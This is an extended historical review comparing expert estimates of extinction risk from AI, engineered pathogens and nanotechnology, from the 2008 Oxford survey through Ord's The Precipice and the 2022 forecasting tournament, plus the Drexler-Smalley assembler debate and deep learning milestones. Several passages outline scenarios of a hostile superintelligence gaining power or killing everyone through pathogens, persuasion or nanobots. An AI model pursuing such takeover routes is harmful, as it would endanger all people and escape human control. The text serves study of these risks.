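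The reply is right that someone can be confident of losing without knowing how. But people trust a chess program because it has won a great many games under the same rules, with the same pieces as its opponent. Even the best program will lose to an ordinary player if it starts with too few pieces, and an AI that starts as software on someone else's computers has no factories or hands. Judging whether the AI is at such a disadvantage requires examining the actual ways it could gain power, which brings back questions about chemistry, laboratories and the time each step takes. If no failed example could weaken the argument, it would apply equally well to hostile aliens.

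The chemical objections to assemblers weaken the case for nanotechnology as a leading existential risk much more than the case for AI. If assemblers are impossible, or too difficult for people to build, the danger that Bostrom ranked first in 2002 largely disappears. A hostile superintelligence would lose its fastest route to independence, but it could still use engineered pathogens, or persuade or pay people to build the machines it needed.

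## Risk estimates from the 2008 Oxford survey to The Precipice and after

Yudkowsky had stopped treating AI as the lesser danger by about 2003, but others who studied these risks took longer. In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI the same median chance of causing human extinction before 2100, 5 percent. Twelve years later, Ord gave AI 10 percent and gave a combined 2 percent to a group of dangers that included nanotechnology. These figures are all guesses, but the 2008 participants also guessed how likely each technology was to cause a smaller disaster, and their answers show how they thought AI differed from the rest.

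### The 2008 survey

The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ran from 17 to 20 July, and Bostrom and Cirkovic launched their essay collection on the first evening. Yudkowsky gave two talks, Treder and Phoenix gave one on molecular manufacturing, and other speakers covered nuclear war, influenza, biotechnology and asteroids. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance that, before 2100, each kind of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone.

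The median extinction estimates were 5 percent each for nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, 4 percent for all wars together, 2 percent for the biggest engineered pandemic, 1 percent for nuclear wars, 0.5 percent for the biggest nanotechnology accident and 0.05 percent for natural pandemics. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Participants evidently agreed with Drexler and Phoenix that deliberate use of nanotechnology was more worrying than accidents, but they hadn't concluded that the technology was safe or impossible.

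Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. If so, the reported medians could be much too high. Suppose five people answer 1, 5, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and four others leave the question blank. The median of the five answers is 5 percent, but if the blanks meant zero, the median for all nine people is 1 percent. People seem most likely to have skipped the technologies they considered science fiction, so the figures for AI and nanotechnology may be the most inflated.

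The two researchers also mentioned biases that could affect the answers. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and a conference on catastrophes supplies plenty of examples. People who attend such a conference are probably also more worried than most already. Some participants wanted governments not to fund technologies like AI and nanotechnology at all, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got them first.

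### How often a disaster would be total

Participants in the 2008 survey rated AI as one of the less likely causes of a large disaster. Their median estimate of the chance that it would kill at least a million people was 10 percent, compared with 25 percent for nanotechnology weapons and 30 percent for an engineered pandemic. Their median estimates for extinction were the same for AI and nanotechnology, apparently because they thought a disaster caused by AI was much more likely to kill everyone.

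Dividing each extinction median by the median for a million deaths gives a rough estimate of how likely a disaster that kills a million people is to kill everyone. The result is about one in two for AI (5/10), one in five for nanotechnology weapons (5/25), one in fifteen for an engineered pandemic (2/30), and less than one in a thousand for natural pandemics.

If we start from a billion deaths instead, the ratios are one in two for nanotechnology weapons and one in five for an engineered pandemic. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5 percent. Taken literally, this means a superintelligence that killed a billion people would always kill everyone else too.

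These ratios are only rough guides, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Imagine three participants whose estimates for a million deaths and for extinction are 5 and 5 percent, 10 and 0.1 percent, and 50 and 10 percent. The medians are 10 and 5 percent, the same as the survey's medians for AI. These medians suggest that 50 percent of such disasters would cause extinction, but the three participants' own estimates put the share at 100, 1 and 20 percent. The questions also differed slightly, since participants estimated deaths from the single biggest pandemic but total deaths from AI.

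Still, the difference between one in two and one in fifteen is large, and it fits the arguments of the time. The question covered only superintelligent AI, not accidents with weaker systems that might kill many people but not everyone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described a machine that would defeat any attempt to correct it. Someone who accepted that description would expect few survivors if the machine turned out to be hostile at all.

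### Could a disease kill everyone?

The ratio for pandemics is low because a disease can kill nearly everyone much more easily than it can kill everyone. If a disease infected all eight billion people and was as deadly as myxomatosis was to Australia's rabbits, it would still leave 16 million alive.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) explain why a sceptic would think disease unlikely to cause human extinction. The disease would have to spread to remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection, cures and other countermeasures. Evolution may also make extinction less likely, because natural pathogens often face a trade-off between killing their hosts and spreading.

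A virus also can't search for the people it has missed, so an isolated community that shuts its borders in time is safe as long as nobody carries the disease in. An intelligent enemy could notice the community and go after it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't think these points ruled out extinction. They noted that disease has driven other species extinct, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. The rat is a weak precedent for humans because its whole population lived on one island. The collapse of Native American peoples after contact with Europeans is a closer precedent. The Massachusett lost 86 percent of their population and the Western Abenaki 98 percent. Losses were especially severe where several diseases arrived at once among people without immunity. But a loss of 98 percent worldwide would still leave 160 million people.

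Their best reply is that a weapons programme wouldn't have to follow the same path as natural evolution. Some diseases kill almost everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached nearly every human community, but no known disease does both while also resisting countermeasures, and evolution is unlikely to produce one that does. The Soviet programme did make agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. This shows that people can make pathogens worse in some respects, but not that anyone could combine every dangerous property in one pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity.

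They also worried about an arsenal of several pathogens. Four epidemics that each killed 98 percent of the people left would reduce eight billion to about 1,300. That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that each epidemic would reach the survivors as easily as the one before. People who survived the first by living far from everyone else would probably survive the second for the same reason.

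An attacker might also want to kill any survivors. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction, and a few other groups have wanted to destroy most or all of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote that such groups had so far lacked the capability. Even a capable group would have little control over the disease after releasing it, and would need people willing and able to keep hunting for survivors while society collapsed.

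So the survivor argument is strong against a single epidemic but weaker against a determined state with many weapons. It also covers only extinction, not whether the survivors would ever rebuild.

It also applies to AI, though less easily. Some forecasters in a 2022 tournament argued that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organisers, others answered that an AI might kill everyone as a side effect. It could use up the resources people need, or lower the Earth's temperature to suit its own machines, without having to search for anyone. The assumption that an AI disaster would kill everyone therefore depends on the AI either having a reason to kill every human or changing the planet on a very large scale.

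### Three ways to estimate the risk from pathogens

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the probability of human extinction from biological weapons, and used three methods because they had little confidence in any one of them.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017) took its first estimate, a 2 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic, from the 2008 survey, so that figure can't count as independent support for the survey. The paper also listed the survey's weaknesses, including the lack of correction for people who didn't respond.

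The second estimate starts from an earlier assessment of research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which put the yearly chance of an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, so the existential risk over a century is 0.00016 to 0.008 percent.

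The result depends mostly on the one in 10,000 figure, which they called "somewhat arbitrary" and meant to be very conservative. If the true figure were one in 100, the result would be a hundred times higher, and there is no past case from which to estimate the true figure.

For the third estimate they used a pattern in the death tolls of past attacks. In biological and chemical terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is roughly a third as likely. If the pattern holds without limit, the chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is

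(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that such a death toll would eventually lead to extinction through the breakdown of society. This gives an extinction risk of 0.0000014 a year, or about 0.014 percent a century. A similar calculation for war gives about 0.005 percent.

The calculation extrapolates from small attacks to an event millions of times larger than any in the data. The estimate could be too high, since real attacks might run into limits long before they killed billions. It could also be far too low, because it assumes future attackers will be no more capable than past ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie said their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build.

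The survey figure is more than 100 times the highest of the other estimates. Each of the lower estimates, which people who distrust guesswork will probably prefer, also includes a guess about how likely a huge disaster is to cause human extinction. The survivor argument is about that same likelihood, so it greatly affects where pathogens rank.

### Ord's figures and his revision

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He did not estimate nanotechnology separately but included it among other dangers from human activity, which he put at 1 in 50 together. His total for all risks was 1 in 6. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), published as the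 virus was spreading through Britain and the United States, he still named AI and engineered pandemics as the most likely causes of human extinction.

The estimated risk from engineered pandemics rose from 2 percent in the 2008 survey to 3.3 percent in Ord's *The Precipice*. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* compares the two figures and notes that Ord counted existential catastrophes of every kind, not only extinction. That difference alone could explain the increase.

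AI was 2.5 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction according to the 2008 medians, and three times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe according to Ord. That is almost no change. Nanotechnology weapons, however, went from level with AI to at most a fifth of it. Pathogens rose to second place mainly because the entries above them dropped away. (War in general, which had 4 percent in 2008, also has no separate line in Ord's list.)

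Ord's critics attacked his figure for pandemics as well as the one for AI. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, from a series of posts that disputes high estimates of existential risk, argues that he doesn't provide enough support for 1 in 30, and points out that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude lower. The comparison is fair but limited, because their low estimates deliberately leave out future technology, which is the main reason Ord was worried. Neither side has a calculation that includes future technology and doesn't rest on a guess.

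The disagreement about AI is even wider. Hadshar puts Fodor's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 percent, 20,000 times lower than Ord's. In his *Critical review of The Precipice*, Fodor argues that the exact numbers matter for Ord's central thesis, that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk. He is answering the objection that the numbers hardly matter because these risks need more attention even if Ord overstated them.

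In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk to effective altruists in February 2024, Ord looked back at his estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while for both AI and pandemics, some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. None of his figures had moved far. He had usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten, so a fairly large change in risk might not alter them.

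On pandemics, he was encouraged by the speed of vaccine development during Covid and by new ways to detect unknown pathogens and clean indoor air. But governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI might help more people make dangerous pathogens.

In *The Precipice*, Ord had concentrated on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI is an agent pursuing a goal. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn from human writing and don't have to act as agents, so he thought the scenario no longer applied directly. He also expected that people would be able to turn them into agents, as companies have since done. Meanwhile, large companies had begun to race one another and governments had started to take an interest. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 stayed roughly the same even though a major premise of the original argument had weakened, because other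 considerations offset this. The estimate therefore looks more like an overall judgement than the result of one argument.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

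The organisers couldn't pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. People who understand the arguments well should also be good at this, but the method may also reward them for knowing their own group. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted other superforecasters more accurately, and that many of them had discussed forecasts with one another at length.

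The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000, or about one survivor for every 1.6 million people. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. That is close to the 2008 survey's threshold of one billion deaths.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. For catastrophe, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. When participants later assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, the extinction estimates rose to 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for AI experts. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do rather than when they would arrive.

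Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent, and biorisk experts at 1 percent. The two groups were proportionally much closer on catastrophe, at 0.8 and 3 percent. The superforecasters' extinction figure isn't unusually low compared with some earlier ones, since Williams lists a 2015 report that also gave about 0.01 percent for engineered pathogens.

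The survivor argument would explain this pattern well. Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was less than three times as likely as one caused by an engineered pathogen, but they thought AI was 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Dividing their medians suggests that about one AI catastrophe in six would cause extinction, compared with one pathogen catastrophe in 80.

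The biorisk experts' medians, however, imply that one pathogen catastrophe in three would be total, slightly more than the one in four implied by the AI experts' medians for AI. Either the survivor argument didn't persuade them, or they were thinking of a very different kind of attack. Williams suggests that they may have included pathogens released by an AI. The figures come from only seven people, half the number who had answered the same question before the tournament.

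The organisers were concerned about information hazards, meaning risks from spreading true information, so they asked about extinction by pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament. They didn't ask for reasons, and teams didn't discuss the question. The forecasters wrote down their arguments about AI and nuclear war, but nobody can check how they reasoned about the deadliest pathogens.

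They did discuss smaller attacks. Several thought it would be easier to create dangerous pathogens than to defend against them. Many doubted that states would want a weapon they couldn't aim, especially when they already had other ways to kill people. That is a good reason to expect infrequent use, but it probably applies less to the rare group that wants to kill everyone.

AI didn't lead on every measure. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's co-authors at the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, superforecasters ended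 up giving the most to nuclear weapons. They seem to have put AI first for additional money partly because it had received so little.

### Whose forecasts to trust

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments. If one group had simply lacked information that the other had, the discussion should have brought their views closer.

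The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote its finding that 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met.

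Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers 38 of them. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

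This counts against the superforecasters' low estimates for AI to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. Two results weaken that evidence: the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Correctly predicting the pace of AI progress also doesn't ensure a correct judgment about whether AI will kill people.

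### Forecasts from 2025

More recent forecasts mostly cover smaller disasters and shorter periods. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a 2025 study of large language models, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching a team of experts at solving virology problems.

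If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 75 years would be about 20 percent at 0.3 percent a year and about 68 percent at 1.5 percent a year. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is tens of thousands of times smaller than one that kills everyone, so these numbers are very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. They matter to the ranking mainly because they link two of its entries, AI and engineered pathogens. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with help from an AI, a forecaster could reasonably count the deaths under either heading.

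In late 2025, a crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7 percent chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. The forecast covers disease outbreaks in animals and plants as well as people, so it is even further from an estimate of extinction risk.

### Comparing the estimates

| Who estimated, and when | Outcome | Horizon | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology |
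|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% weapons, 0.5% accident |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 (historical models only) | Extinction or lasting collapse | One century | – | 0.00016–0.014% | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | One century | 10% | 3.3% | Part of a 2% remainder |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | No separate question |
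| Tournament experts in each field, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 1% | No separate question |
| Biosecurity and biology experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year | – | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI | – |
| RAND forecasters, 2025 | High-consequence event in people, animals or plants | Before 2030 | – | 7% | – |

The estimates in the AI column come from different people, so their rise until 2020 and later fall don't show that the community became more worried and then calmed down. The 2008 figures come from conference attendees who filled in a form, and the 2020 figures come from one philosopher. Most of the superforecasters had no connection with the community, so their low estimates don't show whether anyone inside it had changed their mind.

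The estimates also differ in the outcomes they cover and in how people gave them. The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so the wording would probably affect their answers less, but nobody knows how much less. Even a hundredth of that effect would be far larger than the difference between the 2008 survey and Ord.

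The same people gave estimates twice in only a few cases. Ord's estimates barely changed in four years. In the tournament, few people changed their minds about AI, and the biorisk experts raised their estimate for engineered pathogens only slightly. The superforecasters lowered theirs by a factor of about ten, though 16 of the 89 didn't answer the second survey. The intervals are short and the groups are small, but most estimates changed little. This makes it more plausible that a ranking changes because new people join a field than because existing members change their minds.

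Estimates also differ more between groups of forecasters at any one time than they have changed over time. Between 2008 and 2020, the figure for AI doubled and the figure for engineered pathogens rose by about two thirds. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters used the same definition and deadline, yet they differed eightfold on AI after months of discussion. They differed a hundredfold on extinction by engineered pathogens, which the teams didn't discuss. A very small change in who was answering would be enough to produce the whole rise between 2008 and 2020.

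The estimates vary enormously, but AI ranks above engineered pathogens in every row that covers both. The estimate for AI is higher by a factor of about three among the conference participants, Ord and the tournament's experts, and by much more among the superforecasters. No group, including the biorisk experts, ranked engineered pathogens as the most likely cause of extinction, although many of the experts belonged to overlapping circles and had probably read the same books.

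Nanotechnology had tied for first place in 2008, but by 2022 the organisers of the largest exercise of this kind didn't give it its own question, so they couldn't have recorded a high estimate for it even if participants had held one. The superforecasters' estimates for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to a little under 0.5 percent, while their separate estimate for extinction from any cause was 1 percent. Medians don't have to add up, but the gap may partly reflect dangers the tournament didn't ask about.

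Some of the earlier concern about nanotechnology had also moved into the AI category. Hadshar reports that when the forecasters discussed how an AI might kill everyone, they mentioned nanobots as one method. A participant in 2008 who feared a superintelligence armed with nanotechnology could have counted that danger under nanotechnology weapons, AI, or both, but by 2022 AI was the only category available for it.

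## Molecular manufacturing stalls while deep learning advances

In 2008, survey participants in Oxford gave nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI the same chance of causing human extinction. By the time Ord published his estimates in 2020, nobody had built anything close to an assembler, while AI researchers had found that neural networks, an old method, worked far better than most of them had expected. The dates only partly support the obvious explanation for the new ranking, that AI advanced and nanotechnology stalled.

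### The argument over fingers

The dispute over whether assemblers are possible culminated in 2003 in an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. The journalist Rudy Baum introduced the letters to readers of *Chemical & Engineering News* in *Nanotechnology* (2003).

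Smalley made two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. An assembler would need something like fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and because the fingers would also consist of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and stay attached. The Foresight Institute quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

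Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together, and the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to grip them. One of his designs shows how a tool might release its load. The tool presses a small carbon group against a surface until the group bonds there, twists 90 degrees to break one of its own bonds to the group, and then pulls away to break the last one. Drexler also pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

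Smalley agreed about enzymes, but he wrote that they work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler chose the dry version. A factory like the one in *Nanosystems* needs no enzymes, and most unwanted reactions would never happen in it because the molecules involved would never meet. He thought a device could carry out reaction steps around a million times a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

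In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but rarely the one you want, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley also overstated enzymes' dependence on water. Some enzymes work at temperatures and pressures far outside those of ordinary life, and the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment. But the objection about the short list was serious. A factory could manage with few reactions if they were the right ones, but only experiments could show which reactions work, and Drexler offered theory and computer models while Smalley offered his judgement as a chemist.

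The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, said the following year that no scientific case against Drexler's ideas had held up. That may have been true, but a design can go unrefuted for decades simply because nobody can test it.

Smalley also had reasons beyond chemistry to oppose the idea, which help explain the tone of the exchange but don't affect the chemical arguments. He had campaigned for a national research programme in nanotechnology and believed that talk of its dangers threatened public support. He ended the exchange by accusing Drexler and his colleagues of scaring children. Before a talk to about 700 school students, he had read 30 of their essays, and nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

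### A national programme without assemblers

The programme Smalley wanted was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the American government had established in 2000, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The New Atlantis claimed that lawmakers who discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology were thinking of Drexler's version, not of consumer products such as stain-free trousers. But the money went to other work. Luke Muehlhauser writes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) that the initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible research in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is research of that kind.

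On 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, a new law on nanotechnology research required the National Research Council to study whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. Congress also wanted to know whether self-replicating machines, or the use of nanotechnology to develop AI, needed standards or guidelines.

In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid bump into each other at random and stay together where they fit. *A Matter of Size* found that manufacturers already used this for materials and simple devices. Complicated products are harder because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going in wrongly and a single mistake ruins the product, a device with 1,000 parts will work 99.9 percent of the time, but one with ten million parts will work about once in 22,000 attempts. Building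 something that complex requires controlling where the parts go and throwing out the bad ones, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind.

The committee reached no verdict on Drexler's own proposal. It found the feasibility hard to judge because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas, and calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. It wrote that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, published 54 years before the first satellite reached orbit, and to current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

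Some experiments were encouraging. Researchers had removed selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and used the gaps to place single phosphorus atoms in the crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface at that scale. Chip factories were then making wires 90 nanometres wide, and if the smallest feature kept halving every five years, industry would reach single atoms around 2046. But patterning a surface is still far short of building a factory that can build another factory.

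The committee recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* describes that advice fairly, if optimistically. Nine years later there was still no focused effort to build the technology.

### Open Philanthropy's investigation

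In 2015 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked at whether molecular manufacturing, which it called atomically precise manufacturing, deserved more attention as a global catastrophic risk. Its report, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, is a brief first look based mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the report, had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford.

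Most of the five found some form of the technology plausible in principle, and none told Beckstead that the 2003 letters had settled the question. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Ten years have passed without such a version, but also without that investment, so the forecast has not really been tested.

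In Beckstead's account, the main danger is weapons, well ahead of gray goo. Drexler had estimated in *Nanosystems* that a production system could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A group with one such factory could soon have many, all running on common materials, and could use the factories to make drones or centrifuges for enriching uranium.

Funders also had few options. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making the technology safe, whereas researchers had already published two for AI. He did suggest that designers could limit nanofactories to a fixed range of products that excluded weapons. Policy research seemed premature while scientists disagreed about whether the technology could exist. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but Beckstead was unsure whether faster progress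 was desirable, since it might bring the danger sooner.

Beckstead concluded that molecular manufacturing received little attention but "does not yet pose a significant risk". *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a similar reason for ranking the technology below the organisation's top priorities: few people are investing in it, so the problem is less urgent.

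### Why the field never formed

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists didn't agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to reach it. Jones thought the science was very hard. He also argued that ordinary nanoscience bears directly on the designs in *Nanosystems*, even when the researchers have no interest in assemblers. If he is right, years of well-funded nanoscience have produced evidence that assemblers are difficult, whereas on Drexler's account the lack of progress mostly shows that nobody tried.

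Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy adds a social explanation. Drexler's supporters courted the public before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of the chemists whose help they needed. The chemists resented the publicity and kept them out. Muehlhauser stressed that he didn't know whether this made much difference, and that doubts about feasibility might explain everything. His detailed examples of exclusion, such as blocked memberships and a threatened boycott of a supplier, come from cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later.

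The federal budget for 2015 gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion. In 2013, two nonprofits, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, took in $814,135 and $2,194. The government programme's budget was about 1,800 times their combined income.

Most AI researchers had also neglected neural networks for long periods, but supporters of neural networks could enter public contests with a fixed test, and rivals had to take notice if their program made fewer mistakes. Nobody could hold such a contest for assemblers, and a company can't sell a half-finished assembler. These obstacles probably hurt molecular manufacturing more than incivility did.

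### Images, Atari and Go

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Researchers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the strength of the connections until its answers improve. A "deep" network has many layers of units, so later layers can combine the patterns that earlier layers detect.

The ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, changed the field's reputation. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 60 million adjustable values, trained on 1.2 million photographs. On test data from the 2010 contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right category for 17.0 percent of photographs. A version of the network won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the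 runner-up.

Until then, most computer vision researchers had chosen by hand which features a program should look for. This network learned its own features in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Within about three years, other networks made fewer mistakes than a trained person on the same kind of test.

The result also suggested that using more data and computing power would be an easy way to make further progress. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) reproduces a chart showing that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then about every 5.7 months until around 2015. Over four years, the earlier rate would produce a fourfold increase, and the later rate an increase of more than 300-fold.

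An image classifier has no goal beyond labelling a picture, so it doesn't look much like the machines Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. The system that the London company DeepMind presented in 2013 was closer. It learned to play Atari video games from nothing but the pixels on the screen and the score. For each situation *s* and possible move *a*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total score it can expect from then on. After each move it compares that estimate with

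*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the points it has just won, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the moves *a*′ available there. The factor γ is slightly less than one, so later points count for a little less. Suppose the network expected 10 points from a move. The move wins 1 point, the best estimate from the new situation is 12, and γ is 0.99. The comparison gives 1 + 11.88, or 12.88, so training pushes the original estimate up. After millions of such corrections the program plays well without anyone having told it the rules.

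The first version played seven games, beat earlier methods on six and beat a human expert on three. The version DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 used the same design and settings for all 49 games it played, and on 29 of them it reached at least 75 percent of a professional games tester's score. It scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before winning any points, so random attempts gave it nothing to learn from. The system was far from general intelligence, but a single learning method had mastered dozens of tasks, which contradicted sceptics who thought AI would always need a separate hand-built program for each job.

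Go was a harder test because a player has roughly 250 legal moves at each turn, far too many for a computer to search as chess programs do. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and searched only the lines of play that looked worthwhile. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

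In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. The match in Seoul took place less than two years after the book came out. This was only one forecast about a board game, but it suggested that steady past progress was a poor guide to what deep learning would do next.

### The reception of Superintelligence

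Bostrom's book appeared in the summer of 2014, between the two versions of the Atari system. Elon Musk recommended it that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates praised it too. Earlier writers on the subject had met a different reception. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees, himself very worried about new technology, had placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

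Many AI researchers remained unconvinced. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the worry was premature, since Mars could become overcrowded only after people had settled there.

*Superintelligence* contains little about deep learning. Its main arguments for why a superintelligence might be dangerous come from work that Bostrom and others did before 2012. The new deep learning results therefore can't have produced those arguments, though they probably made readers more willing to listen. Burden and colleagues suggest that the book's publicity may have contributed to the later growth in AI safety research and funding. But deep learning was drawing money and talent into AI in the same years, so it is very hard to say how much of that growth the book caused.

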